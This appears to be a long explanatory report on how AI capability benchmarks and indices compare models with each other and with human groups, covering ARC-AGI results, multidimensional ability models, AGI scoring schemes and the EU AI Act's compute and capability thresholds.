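Fable 5.2's most impressive result is on the Remote Labor Index, which gives AI agents real freelance projects and counts how often their work is at least as good as a professional's. Anthropic's announcement of Fable 5.2 lists a score of 41.3%, against about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. This result does not belong in the table because the comparison is with the earlier Astra, and GPT-6.2 Astra may have narrowed or closed the gap. Mowshowitz singles out Fable 5.2's gain on the index as large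 and important, but notes that Opus 5.5 is still ahead of it on two tests in which a judge assesses finished work.

Test conditions can differ even when the same organization tests every model. The Center for AI Safety, which helped create the Remote Labor Index, runs each model in the strongest agent software for its family, according to its *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The scores therefore compare combinations of model and software.

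Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gives more results for the previous pair on two indices, each of which combines several benchmarks. The Epoch index figures come from Lee.

| Test | Claude Fable 5.1 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 164 | 166 |
| Epoch, software engineering | 167 | 164 |
| Epoch, mathematics | below 170 | 170 (a record) |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 66 | 61 |
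| Artificial Analysis Coding Agent Index | 70 | 67 |
| Epoch's own work, October | 65% | 65% |

These profiles cross too, and the two general indices rank the models in opposite orders. Epoch's method gives a 99% probability that GPT-6 Astra is more capable, while Artificial Analysis puts Fable 5.1 five points ahead. Each ranking can be correct for the benchmarks it uses. The 99% accounts for uncertainty about each model's position on Epoch's scale, but not for the choice of benchmarks that define the scale. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra vs. Claude Fable 5.1* found no universal winner and noted that neither company had tested its model against the other's.

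### How much a tie can hide

The gap between 65% and 82% is about 0.9 in log-odds. That corresponds to about 11 index points on a benchmark as shallow as WeirdML, but about four on one as steep as ARC-AGI, slightly less than the five-point difference in software specialisation between Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra. If Epoch's tasks have a steep curve, ordinary specialisation could explain why two models that tie on the index differ by 17 percentage points on those tasks. If the curve is shallow, the tasks probably depend on something that the benchmarks largely miss.

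A tie is evidence that neither model is a year ahead of the other across the board, since that would normally mean a gap of about 14 points. Someone who knew only the index scores would have no reason to expect either model to do better on a new benchmark of the same general kind. But a tie gives a buyer little reason to treat the two models as interchangeable for a particular job. GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol both scored 61 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, yet OpenAI reports that Astra scored 72.6% on the computer-use test OSWorld 2.0 in about half the time Sol took to score 65.7%.

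Tied models may not stay tied, because Epoch refits the whole index as results come in, which can change a model's score even if its own data have not changed. GPT-6 Astra scored 166 in Lee's analysis and 169 by 11 November. A law with a cutoff of 168 would have covered it only at the later score.

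## Have AI systems surpassed humans? A comparison on four axes

A capability index can include people if researchers treat each group of people as another test-taker. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, a research group, has tried this in two studies. The first gave each model and each group of people one capability score, as the Epoch index does for models. The second, from September 2026, gave each of them four scores. Both studies are relevant to the claim that AI has surpassed humans, but that claim is ambiguous unless it is clear which people and tasks are meant, and whether AI must lead on average or on every dimension.

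### Why one axis failed

When the first study included all 38 benchmarks, average people came out as more capable than experts because the two groups had taken different tests. Most scores for average people came from puzzles and common-sense questions, which are easy for people and used to be hard for AI models. The index's difficulty ratings depend mainly on how models perform, so average people got a high capability score for passing these tests. The experts had mostly taken science exams, on which they lost more marks.

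More data would help with that problem, but a deeper one is that a single number implies that whoever has the higher capability has the higher expected score on every benchmark. People and models don't fit this. In the test described in Epoch AI's *VPCT*, three volunteers all scored 100% at predicting which bucket a rolling ball would land in. On the four-option science questions of GPQA Diamond, people with or studying for PhDs in other fields scored 22%, slightly worse than guessing. Many models do well on the science questions and badly on the ball test.

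The lab first tried dropping eight benchmarks that people find easy. The human groups then ranked in the expected order, and the lab concluded that models had passed average people in late 2022, skilled generalists in early 2024 and experts in 2025. It limited this conclusion to technical and scientific tests, which is an important limit because the eight dropped benchmarks were the ones most likely to show people ahead.

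### Four abilities instead of one

The second study keeps the puzzles and uses a *multidimensional item response model*. Each test-taker has four abilities. Each benchmark has a difficulty, a score g that guessing would earn, and four positive weights that determine how much each ability counts. The expected score takes three steps:

1. Multiply each ability by the benchmark's weight for it, and add the results.
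2. Subtract the difficulty to get x.
3. Put x through the Epoch index's S-shaped curve, changed to start at g instead of zero:

expected score = g + (1 − g) / (1 + e^(−x))

An invented example with two abilities shows how profiles can now cross. The puzzle test has a weight of 1 on puzzle ability and 0.1 on science, and the exam has these weights reversed. Both have a difficulty of 1, and guessing earns 25% on the exam and nothing on the puzzles.

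| | Puzzle ability | Science ability | Puzzle test | Science exam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 2 | 0 | 73% | 48% |
| Model | 0 | 2 | 31% | 80% |

Because the abilities are added together, a strong one can compensate for a weak one. If its science ability were 20, the model could match the person's 73% on the puzzles with no puzzle ability, which seems wrong for a test that requires solving puzzles. The lab also tried a version in which a benchmark needs all its abilities at once, but the fitting procedure did not converge. A version in between worked only under heavy constraints and predicted scores less well.

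The lab compared the models by estimating how well each would predict a score left out of the data. For each model, it summed the log probabilities assigned to the left-out scores. The four-axis model's total was about 1,000 higher than the one-axis model's, with a standard error of 33, but only about 190 higher than the three-axis model's. Most of the improvement therefore comes from going from one axis to three.

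### A partial order for people

Only 6% of the possible combinations of test-taker and benchmark have a score, and the average test-taker has about six scores from which to estimate four abilities. Without further assumptions, repeated runs of the model produced different axes, so the lab added two assumptions. The first favors estimates in which each new release in a model family is better than the last, though the data can override it. The second fixes the order of the human tiers.

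The nine tiers are average people, skilled generalists, domain experts, committees of each of these three, top performers, and two groups of high-school students. The lab required a domain expert to be at least as good as a skilled generalist on all four abilities, and a committee to be at least as good as one of its members, so a higher tier either dominates a lower one or equals it. The lab left pairs with no obvious order unranked, such as a committee of experts and a top performer. It also assumed nothing about the size of the gaps between tiers.

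The comparison assumes that experts are at least as good as less specialised people at everything. This is a sensible use of a partial order, but some of the results depend heavily on it. The lab's table has no expert scores on ARC-AGI-1, ARC-AGI-2 or VPCT, the three tests that define the puzzle axis, so experts rank high on that axis largely because of the assumption. A chemist may well be better than average at puzzles, but these data can't confirm it.

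The labels are uncertain too. One university student with three International Mathematical Olympiad gold medals scored 90% on a mathematics benchmark. The first study classified that student as a top performer, and the second as a domain expert.

### Results on the four axes

The lab named each axis after the benchmarks that depend almost entirely on it.

| Axis | Benchmarks that define it | Best models at the start of September 2026 |
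|---|---|---|
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | GPQA, FrontierMath, WMDP (questions on hazardous biology and chemistry) | Above all nine human tiers |
| Fluid intelligence | ARC-AGI-1, ARC-AGI-2, VPCT | Probably above average people, below experts |
| Agentic capabilities | Remote Labor Index, SWE-Bench Pro, GBAEval | About level with skilled generalists |
| Legacy QA | Older question sets such as OpenBookQA and BoolQ | Below people, but no current model has taken the main tests |

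The science result has the firmest support. Experts working in their own field scored 81% on GPQA Diamond, while the best model in the study scored 95%. On WMDP's chemistry questions, the figures were 43% and 81%. The lab estimates an 85% to 95% probability that models have passed the human tiers on this axis. It also notes that these tests mostly measure broad recall, which is only part of doing science.

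The evidence for the agentic result is much weaker, because none of the three benchmarks that define the axis has a human score in the lab's table. The human tiers come from a few other measurements, such as the 72% that people unfamiliar with the software scored on OSWorld, a computer-use test.

People appear to lead on Legacy QA only because developers stopped running the tests. The eight benchmarks that most purely define this axis have no results from models released after mid-2024, and most of the models tested on them already scored around 90%.

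Four of the ten runs also placed the human tiers differently while fitting the scores equally well. Compared with the other six, they put people an average of 2.7 units lower on agentic tasks and 0.7 higher on puzzles. In those four runs, the best models were about to pass every human tier on agentic tasks but were still behind average people on puzzles. On science, the tiers moved by only 0.04. The claim that AI had passed average people therefore held in all ten runs for science, but failed in those four for puzzles.

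### The puzzle axis after GPT-6 Astra

In an analysis finished at the end of August, the lab projected that models would match domain experts on fluid intelligence by spring 2027 and pass top performers by mid-2028. On 2 September, ARC Prize's *Results* added OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which scored almost perfectly on the newest puzzle test, ARC-AGI-3.

*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes small turn-based games with no instructions. The player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and then reach that goal. The games avoid language and outside knowledge, and the score depends on how many actions the player needs. In July the record rose from 8% to 30%. GPT-6 Astra then scored 99.9%, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

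That score depends on the *harness*, the software that connects a model to the games. Under ARC Prize's standard harness, Astra could carry forward only the notes it wrote for itself, and its best score was 62.7%. It reached 99.9% with a harness that also preserved its hidden reasoning between moves and condensed long conversations. ARC Prize thinks a truly general system should succeed under the standard conditions, and it now reports both scores. The 99.9% score seems fairer for comparing Astra with people, because people remember what they were thinking a move ago.

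Other developers have since caught up. By 20 November, GPT-6.2 had scored 100% on ARC Prize's list, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon 99% and Claude Fable 5.2 98%. The best AI scores on the two older tests compare with the lab's human figures as follows.

| Test | Average person | Stronger human comparison | Best AI score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 77% | 98% (science and engineering graduates) | 98.5% |
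| ARC-AGI-2 | 60% | about 100% (a panel, pooling several people's answers) | 95.8% |

The best models are well ahead of average people on both tests and about level with the graduates on the first, but they still trail the panel on the second. Astra improved little on ARC-AGI-2, where its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, already had 92.5% in July. It improved much more on ARC-AGI-3, which makes the lab's estimated dates for passing experts look too late. Checking that would require giving experts the same puzzles and refitting the statistical model.

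The claim also applies only to some models. An October version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 78% on ARC-AGI-2, well above the average person, but only 6% on ARC-AGI-3. Even "abstract puzzles" covers at least two abilities, and a model can be good at one and bad at the other.

### Typical people, the best people and experts

ARC Prize states that humans can solve 100% of ARC-AGI-3. That figure describes people as a group. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the foundation tested 458 members of the public, usually with ten or more trying each game, and kept a game only if at least two of them beat it. On the 25 public games, people finished 145 of their 342 attempts, or 42%, so a typical person given a random game would probably fail to finish it.

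ARC Prize measures efficiency on each level against the median number of actions people took, counting only people who completed the level. Astra needed fewer actions than this median on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. It is therefore safe to say that Astra plays these games better than most people. It is less clear whether it plays them better than the best people. ARC Prize originally used the second-best player as its standard, but switched to the median because one lucky run could decide the score for a level.

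A board game allows a direct comparison of AI models with both typical and top human players. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* describes a test in which people and models each play an obscure, complicated game ten times, and only the better of the last two playthroughs counts. Fifteen people took part and 13 finished. Since the release of GPT-6 Astra, frontier models have scored above the median person on average but have only occasionally matched the top one. Astra's first results relied on a single card that let it skip much of the strategy. The best human player had used the same card, which Epoch AI later banned.

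"Expert" is also ambiguous because the 81% on GPQA Diamond combines biologists' scores on biology questions, chemists' on chemistry and physicists' on physics. No single person has that combination of expertise. If the exam were split equally among the three sciences, a chemist who did as well as the non-experts outside chemistry would score about 42% overall. OpenAI reports 96% for Astra, which is higher than both figures.

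The evidence on committees comes mostly from mathematics. Teams of strong students and specialists, 40 people in all, collectively solved 35% of a set of FrontierMath problems in four and a half hours with internet access. Astra has since scored 97.6% on the benchmark's hardest tier, though on different problems and without the same time limit. The lab's committee scores for law and finance measure how often experts agreed with each other, not how well they did on a test.

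### Nine indicators from the OECD

All of these tests run on a computer. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has nine indicators that cover a wider range of human abilities, including social interaction, vision and handling objects. Each indicator has five levels. Level 1 covers problems that AI solved long ago, and level 5 means AI can replicate every aspect of the human ability.

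The expert group put AI at level 3 for language, creativity, vision, and knowledge and memory, and at level 2 for social interaction, problem solving, critical thinking, handling objects and robotic intelligence. On this scale, AI had not matched people on any of the nine indicators. The ratings describe November 2024, when GPT-4o was a leading model, and the OECD published them as a beta version. The group designed the scales with past achievements at the lower levels and unsolved problems at the upper ones. A rating of 2 or 3 therefore partly reflects how the group drew the scale, and a two-level gap may be much bigger on one indicator than on another.

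The nine ratings don't describe any one system, either. The 3 for creativity is based on AlphaZero, a program that plays board games, while language models were typically at level 2. On social interaction, GPT-4o and Sony's robot dog AIBO are both at level 2. GPT-4o was better at remembering and solving problems, while AIBO has a body and basic perception, so the two are incomparable despite having the same rating.

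For particular jobs, the OECD proposes a comparison that works like dominance. Full automation is possible if AI has every capability a job requires, and if it has only some, people could supply the rest. *The OECD AI exposure measure* applies the indicators to occupations by calculating the gap between AI's level and the level each job needs. According to Digital Watch's *New OECD measure compares AI and job capabilities*, office and administrative support has the smallest total gap, followed by production, food service and sales.

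### Readings of "surpasses humans"

The evidence supports some versions of the claim and not others.

| Claim about the best AI models | Supported? |
|---|---|
| They beat average people on expert science questions | Yes, by a wide margin |
| They beat experts on exam questions in the experts' own field | Yes, on GPQA Diamond and WMDP |
| They beat committees of experts | Probably, on mathematics problems |
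| They beat average people at abstract puzzles | Yes, on all three ARC tests |
| They beat the best people at learning new games | Not consistently |
| They do freelance projects as well as professionals | No: 41% of projects for Claude Fable 5.2 |
| One system beats average people on every dimension | Not shown |
| AI is ahead of people on average | Depends on the weights |

A reader of the lab's first study objected that AI hadn't surpassed average people or experts, because both still had jobs. The lab replied that experts had taken these tests and done worse than the models, but that this did not mean models could replace them at work. Both points are right, because the tests and the jobs involve different tasks. The freelance result also depends on which people AI is compared with. An average person would probably complete far fewer than 41% of projects in fields such as animation or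 architecture to a professional standard, so AI may be better than most people on that test but still worse than professionals in those fields.

The claim that AI systems surpass humans on every dimension is false if people lead on even one. Nobody has given a current model the tests that define the Legacy QA axis, and the OECD's ratings for physical skills were low and are now two years old. Each test may have some system that outscores average people, but that would not show that any single system outscores them on all the tests.

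The claim about averages needs weights, and also a decision about how far a strength can offset a weakness. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* makes both explicit. Its weights come from 410 workers, who each chose the five abilities that mattered most for an activity and divided 100 points among them. With weights w and ability levels θ, the score is

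suitability = (Σ w × θ^p)^(1/p)

At p = 1 this is an ordinary weighted average, and at p = 0, which the researchers chose, it is a geometric mean like the HDI's. As p falls, weak abilities count for more, and as p approaches negative infinity, only the weakest matters.

Suppose an AI system has levels of 9 and 1 on two equally weighted abilities, and a person has 4 on both. The AI leads by 5 to 4 at p = 1 (the arithmetic mean), but the person leads by 4 to 3 at p = 0 (the geometric mean) and by 4 to 1 if only the weakest ability counts.

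This matters for real profiles because the workers gave planning some of the highest weights in nearly every activity, and planning was one of the AI systems' weakest abilities. Most of those systems were well below the current frontier. The researchers have not yet measured any human profiles, but they suggest giving people selections of the same test questions, which would put humans and AI systems on one scale.

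## Scores of general intelligence built from separate abilities

If the choice of tests decides which system ranks higher, one response is to include every possible test. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) does this in theory by defining an agent's intelligence as its weighted performance in every environment that a computer could simulate. An agent is anything that chooses actions, and an environment responds to each action with an observation and a reward. Examples of environments include chess and guessing how many of two tossed coins will land heads. The rewards in any environment add up to at most 1.

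### Weights for every computable environment

There are infinitely many environments, so giving them all the same positive weight would make the weights add up to infinity. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight, because they think an intelligent agent should prefer the simplest explanation that fits what it has seen. An environment's complexity K is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that produces it:

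intelligence = sum over all environments of 2^(−K) × expected total reward

The universal intelligence measure halves an environment's weight for each extra bit in the shortest program that describes it. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) describes the measure as a theoretical definition that is unsuitable for testing real agents directly.

The length of a program depends on the programming language, or formally on the *reference machine* that runs it. Switching machines changes every complexity by at most a fixed number of bits, so *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* treats the choice of machine as harmless. But a difference of 20 bits can multiply or divide an environment's weight by about a million, because the weight depends exponentially on complexity.

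Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that any valid set of weights remains valid if most of the weight is moved to one computable environment, as long as the old weights keep some share. Suppose agent A averages 0.9 under the original weights and agent B, which always presses the same button, averages 0.1. If 99% of the weight moves to an environment that gives a reward of 1 to an agent that only ever presses B's button and 0 to any other agent, B's score rises to 0.991 and A's falls to 0.009, which reverses their ranking.

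Leike and Hutter's own, subtler construction adds an environment that matches the usual mixture of environments until the agent departs from a chosen way of behaving, and then gives no further reward. Weights like these can give a score close to the minimum to AIXI, a theoretical agent that gets the highest possible score under the original weights, and a score close to the maximum to any agent that a computer could run. The weights are contrived, and a natural choice of reference machine might rule them out, but Leike and Hutter saw no prospect of agreement on what a natural machine is.

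Dropping the weights doesn't help either, because Leike and Hutter also proved that when every computable environment counts as a dimension, no agent dominates any other. If two agents ever act differently in the same situation, some environment leads to that situation and rewards only the second agent's action. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) gives the example of Google's self-driving car, which would drive more safely than AIXI because it starts with knowledge of roads, but would do worse at tasks unrelated to driving. A usable score therefore requires someone to choose a shorter list of tasks.

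### Ten abilities with equal weights

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that at least matches a well-educated adult in the range and level of its thinking. The paper scores AI on ten abilities taken from Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by studying which of people's scores on mental tests rise and fall together. Each ability is worth ten points, and a total of 100 means AGI.

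| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5 scores higher than GPT-4 on seven abilities and the same on the other three, so no choice of weights could put GPT-4 ahead. The weights do affect how far GPT-5 seems to be from AGI. If each weight can range from 5% to 15%, GPT-5's total can range from 43.5% to 70.5%.

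Under this definition, the weights don't affect whether a system counts as AGI, because with any positive weights a total of 100 requires full marks on all ten abilities. Arguments about the weights are about how to measure progress towards AGI.

Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that other weights could be reasonable and that the total could mislead. A system that scored 90% overall but 0% on memory storage would have a kind of amnesia, so they recommend publishing the whole profile. They also compare intelligence to an engine limited by its weakest part, which is hard to reconcile with adding up the scores. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects that equal weights penalize a system with no long-term memory only as much as one that is slow, although being unable to retain anything new seems a much more basic failure.

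### Averages that penalise weak abilities

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, replaces the sum with a measure that penalises weak abilities. It uses the same family of averages as the suitability score for workplace tasks, but with equal weights. Setting p = 1 gives the arithmetic mean and p = 0 the geometric mean. Setting p = −1 gives the harmonic mean (the number of abilities divided by the sum of 1/score), which penalises low scores even more. Fourati calculates the average for every p from −1 to 1 and then takes the mean of the results.

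The table shows the three main averages for GPT-5's profile, first with its actual memory storage score and then with two higher scores. Fourati also raised the memory storage score to 30% to show how much fixing one weakness could add.

| Memory storage | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (actual) | 57% | 0% | 0% |
| 10% | 58% | 49% | 37% |
| 30% | 60% | 54% | 49% |

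Hendrycks and colleagues published their scores in whole points, so the lowest score above zero for any ability is 10%. If GPT-5 had received one point for memory storage instead of zero, its arithmetic mean would have been one percentage point higher and its geometric mean 49 points higher. The geometric mean is so sensitive here that using it would require much more precise scores.

Fourati reports 58%, 16% and 0% for GPT-5 on the three averages, and 24% on the combined measure. GPT-4 gets 7% on the combined measure. GPT-5's arithmetic mean differs by a point from Hendrycks and colleagues' current total. The geometric mean of any profile containing a zero is zero, and GPT-5's is 16% only because Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny positive number. Taken literally, Fourati's formula sets this floor at 0.000001 on a scale from 0 to 100, which would give about 10%. The reported 16% matches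 a floor a hundred times higher, and there is no reason in GPT-5's abilities to prefer either floor.

A single zero also lowers the combined measure sharply. If zeros stayed zero, a system with full marks on nine abilities and nothing on the tenth would score about 36%, the same as a system that scored 36% on everything. That may be right for someone asking whether an AI could replace a person in every kind of mental work, but it seems wrong for someone asking how much the system can do.

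The result also depends on how finely the abilities are divided. GPT-5 scores four points out of ten for vision: two out of four for perception, two out of three for generating images, and zero for both visual reasoning and scanning a complicated picture. Vision therefore scores 40% as a single ability but includes two zeros when split into four. When Fourati also used geometric means within each ability, the scores for vision, hearing and speed fell to almost zero. Fourati takes this as a sign that the ten original scores are too generous, but it is at least as much a problem for the measure, because almost any system will have a zero somewhere if the abilities are divided finely enough. The arithmetic mean stays the same however the tasks are grouped, as long as each task keeps its weight.

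As support, Fourati notes that two versions of GPT-5 scored 10% and 18% on the puzzle test ARC-AGI-2, which is closer to GPT-5's 24% than to its 58%. That match was probably a coincidence. Doroshenko (2026), in *AI Benchmark Digest*, lists GPT-5.5 at 85% on the same test in April 2026. The puzzles don't test long-term memory, and a system with no long-term memory could not score above about 40% on Fourati's measure, however good it was at puzzles.

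Whether strengths can make up for weaknesses is partly an empirical question. Hendrycks and colleagues describe how developers compensate for a model's poor long-term memory by giving it huge amounts of text at once, and for its unreliable recall by letting it search. They call these workarounds "capability contortions" and argue that they are expensive and fail on tasks that need weeks of accumulated context. But the workarounds often succeed on shorter tasks, so a measure that doesn't let strengths offset weaknesses would understate what the system can do.

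*An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (Chojecki, 2025) also uses a geometric mean, with weights, and adds minimum scores for each level of the scale. Its ten dimensions are closer to work than to mental tests, and include planning, coordination with others, economic output and control of a physical body. Unless the formula had a floor, a program without a body could therefore score zero overall. The choice of dimensions matters even more with a geometric mean than with a sum, because a very low score on one unsuitable dimension can cancel high scores on all the others.

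### Missing scores for 2026 models

Nobody seems to have published the ten scores for a 2026 model. Hendrycks and colleagues' website lists only GPT-4 and GPT-5. Fourati applied the combined measure to four models from 2025, including Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, but used 17 benchmarks instead of the ten abilities. Models with similar arithmetic means could differ much more once the average penalised weak results.

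Results on other benchmarks can't show what newer models would score. The record on Epoch AI's index rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 162 for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, and has risen further since, but a single number doesn't indicate whether the newer models can store memories. The large gain on ARC-AGI-2 also reveals little about the total. Hendrycks and colleagues count abstract puzzles under on-the-spot reasoning, where GPT-5 already had seven points out of ten, so even full marks would add only three. A large gain in memory storage could add ten and would affect Fourati's measure far more. The 57% therefore describes a model released in August 2025 and is a poor guide to how close today's systems are to AGI.

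### When is a model general-purpose?

The EU's AI Act needs a test of generality because it places legal duties on developers of general-purpose models. The Act defines these models as ones that display significant generality and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and it has a separate test for the most advanced ones. *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation* (Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to measure generality but leaves the choice of cutoff to the authorities. The study, written for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, does not represent the Commission's position.

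Burden and colleagues start with 14 abilities and keep four: attention and search, comprehension and expression, learning and abstraction, and quantitative and logical reasoning. They measure these abilities with ADeLe, a set of over 16,000 questions. A language model follows written guidelines to rate how much of each ability a question demands. An AI model's level on an ability is the demand at which it gets half the questions right. When measuring one ability, the researchers leave out questions that demand more of any other, so that poor reading, for instance, is less likely to lower a reasoning score.

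They calculated three averages for 15 models, including these six:

| Model | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | 5.33 | 5.26 | 5.19 |
| OpenAI o1-mini | 4.44 | 4.42 | 4.40 |
| GPT-4o | 3.90 | 3.87 | 3.84 |
| LLaMA-3.1-405B | 3.73 | 3.71 | 3.70 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.30 | 2.28 | 2.26 |
| Babbage-002 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.43 |

All three averages put the 15 models in the same order, so Burden and colleagues think the simplest one, the arithmetic mean, is a reasonable choice.

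The averages are close because the scores are balanced. The gap between the arithmetic and geometric means is roughly the variance of the scores divided by twice their mean. For o1, the gap implies a standard deviation of about 0.9, or 16% of its mean score. The standard deviation of GPT-5's scores on ten abilities is 55% of their mean. Part of this difference comes from the choice of abilities. Burden and colleagues' list of 14 included memory, vision and hearing, but their final four did not, and GPT-5 scored badly on several of those abilities in the other study. Burden and colleagues' finding that the type of average hardly matters may therefore not hold for a broader list.

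The cutoff matters much more than the choice of average. Eight of the 15 models count as general-purpose at a cutoff of 3.5, four at 4.0, and only o1 at 4.5. Burden and colleagues tried cutoffs from 1 to 5 in steps of 0.25, and on their published figures each model gets the same classification with all three averages at every cutoff.

They suggest that a cutoff of 4.0 matches people's intuitions about which models are truly general-purpose, and give GPT-4o as an example, but GPT-4o scores 3.90, just below that cutoff. GPT-3.5 Turbo would miss even a cutoff of 3, although people used it for many kinds of tasks. The Act's explanatory text is more inclusive and treats models as general if they have at least a billion parameters and were trained on large amounts of data in the usual way. Even LLaMA-3.2-1B, which averages only 1.61, would then count.

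Burden and colleagues also consider rules without an average. An intersection rule would require a model to reach the cutoff on all four abilities, and a counting rule might require three. They see the counting rule as one possible approach, because even very capable models have an occasional blind spot. Suppose a model scores 6, 6, 6 and 0, and the cutoff is 4:

| Rule | Result | General-purpose? |
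|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 4.5 | Yes |
| Geometric mean | 0 | No |
| Harmonic mean | 0 | No |
| All four abilities | 3 of 4 pass | No |
| At least three abilities | 3 of 4 pass | Yes |

Burden and colleagues recommend the geometric or harmonic mean to anyone who wants to be more cautious about calling a model general-purpose. Both averages penalise weaknesses, which makes sense for a label that marks an achievement, such as AGI. But the general-purpose label brings legal duties, so using either average would impose those duties on fewer developers. A developer could exempt a model by leaving it unable to do arithmetic, however capable it was at everything else. Under the counting rule, the developer would have to give up two abilities.

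### Domain scores that do not compose

Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, separates three questions that a single total tends to merge.

- **Common scale.** Is a ten-point gain in mathematics the same amount of improvement as a ten-point gain in hearing? Giving both a scale from 0 to 100 does not make it so. Equal weights don't guarantee equal influence either. Memory storage has the same weight as on-the-spot reasoning, but it contributes nothing to the 30-point gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5, while reasoning contributes seven points.
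- **Acceptable compensation.** May a strength in one ability make up for a weakness in another? The answer depends on the use. It may be fine for a general description, but skill with numbers does not excuse a legal memo that cites a case nobody can find.
- **Projection to new tasks.** Does the score predict how the system will do on tasks or under conditions that the tests left out? A total can pass this test without measuring any single underlying ability, and it can fail even if the scale and weights are sound.

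Reynolds mainly argues that evidence that two steps work separately need not show that they work together. Suppose an AI model answers 90% of legal questions correctly when given the relevant texts. In another study, lawyers catch 99% of the invented citations in drafts from a product that searches for cases itself. These findings don't show that the reviewed drafts are reliable. If the product misses an essential case in 20% of drafts, and the lawyers check only the citations they can see, a fifth of the final memos will be seriously flawed. Both findings can still be true, because neither study tested for missing cases.

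Another of Reynolds's invented examples shows how relying on an average can lead to the wrong decision. A law firm tests an assistant on two kinds of employment question and will accept serious errors in at most 3% of reviewed memos. It finds serious errors in 1 of 200 memos about termination clauses (0.5%) and 18 of 200 about notice periods (9%). The average is 4.75%, so a firm that looked only at the average would reject both uses, even though the error rate for termination clauses is within its limit. If 90% of its requests were about termination clauses, the weighted average would be 1.35% and the firm would accept both, even though the error rate for notice periods is above the limit.

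Totals can also hide changes in individual answers. Reynolds cites an experiment that added irrelevant material to benchmark questions. Across 32 comparisons between models and benchmarks, the average score typically changed by less than one percentage point, but scores on individual questions changed by almost seven points on average, some up and some down.

### The case for a total

A total is still a good guide to each ability if abilities tend to rise together. Reynolds cites a study by Ilić and Gignac of 591 models and 12 tests, which found a strong general factor. The pattern may be getting weaker. In a preliminary analysis by Krakauer, also cited by Reynolds, one component accounted for 92% of the variation on four benchmarks in 2023–2024, but only 64% once models that reason at length before answering were included. At 64%, a total can still separate systems that are far apart, but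 not close rivals.

There is also some evidence that ability scores predict results on new tasks. Burden and colleagues report that predictions based on ADeLe routinely reach an AUROC of at least 0.85. This means that if we pick at random one question the model got right and one it got wrong, the method gives the first a higher chance of success at least 85% of the time. But these predictions use the separate abilities and the demands of each question, so they are evidence for keeping the profile as well as the total.

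Reynolds prefers to test the complete system on the work it will do. That suits a law firm, which knows what its clients ask and can have lawyers check the answers. But a regulator often has to act before most uses of a model exist, and it can't run a separate study for each one. Reynolds accepts that a benchmark can help choose which systems to test further. A total score can do that without predicting performance on every task, because the main harm from including a system by mistake is an unnecessary evaluation.

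An arithmetic mean is better than an average that penalises weaknesses for deciding which systems to evaluate. A system with poor memory may be very good at chemistry or hacking, so its poor memory is no reason to skip the evaluation. A system that is very good in only one area can still have a low mean, so a regulator worried about a particular danger would also need a cutoff for the ability that makes it possible.

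## European law: two ways to compare one model with another

The European Union decides which AI models need closer examination by comparing models with each other. The AI Act gives a developer extra duties if its model reaches the level of the most advanced models. The Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to meeting those duties, lifts some of them if the model is no more capable than one whose risks a developer has already found acceptable. Only the Code explains what should happen when each model is more capable than the other in some respects.

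### What the Act asks

The extra duties apply to general-purpose models with *systemic risk*, a risk of large-scale harm that comes with the strongest models' capabilities. Developers must test these models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. A model belongs in this class if it has *high-impact capabilities*, which Article 3(64) defines as capabilities that "match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose AI ...".

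The Act starts from training compute, which is easier to measure than capability. It presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, according to the European Commission's answers to developers' questions. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that amount, or of learning that the model will reach it. The developer can argue at the same time that the model does not match the most advanced ones. If the Commission agrees, the extra duties end; otherwise, they apply from the moment the model crossed the threshold. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models.

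Training compute is a single number, so it can rank any two models. But the presumption can cover a weaker model without covering a stronger one. Suppose one developer trains a model with 1.2 × 10^25 operations, and another uses better data to train a model that beats it on every benchmark with only 0.8 × 10^25. The presumption covers only the first model, and the Commission would have to designate the second to bring it under the same rules. The threshold also covers more models as computing gets cheaper. Siméon Campos, who founded the risk management organisation SaferAI, reported in a talk that the Code's chairs had publicly suggested raising the threshold to 10^26 (Campos (2025), in *The EU Code of Practice*).

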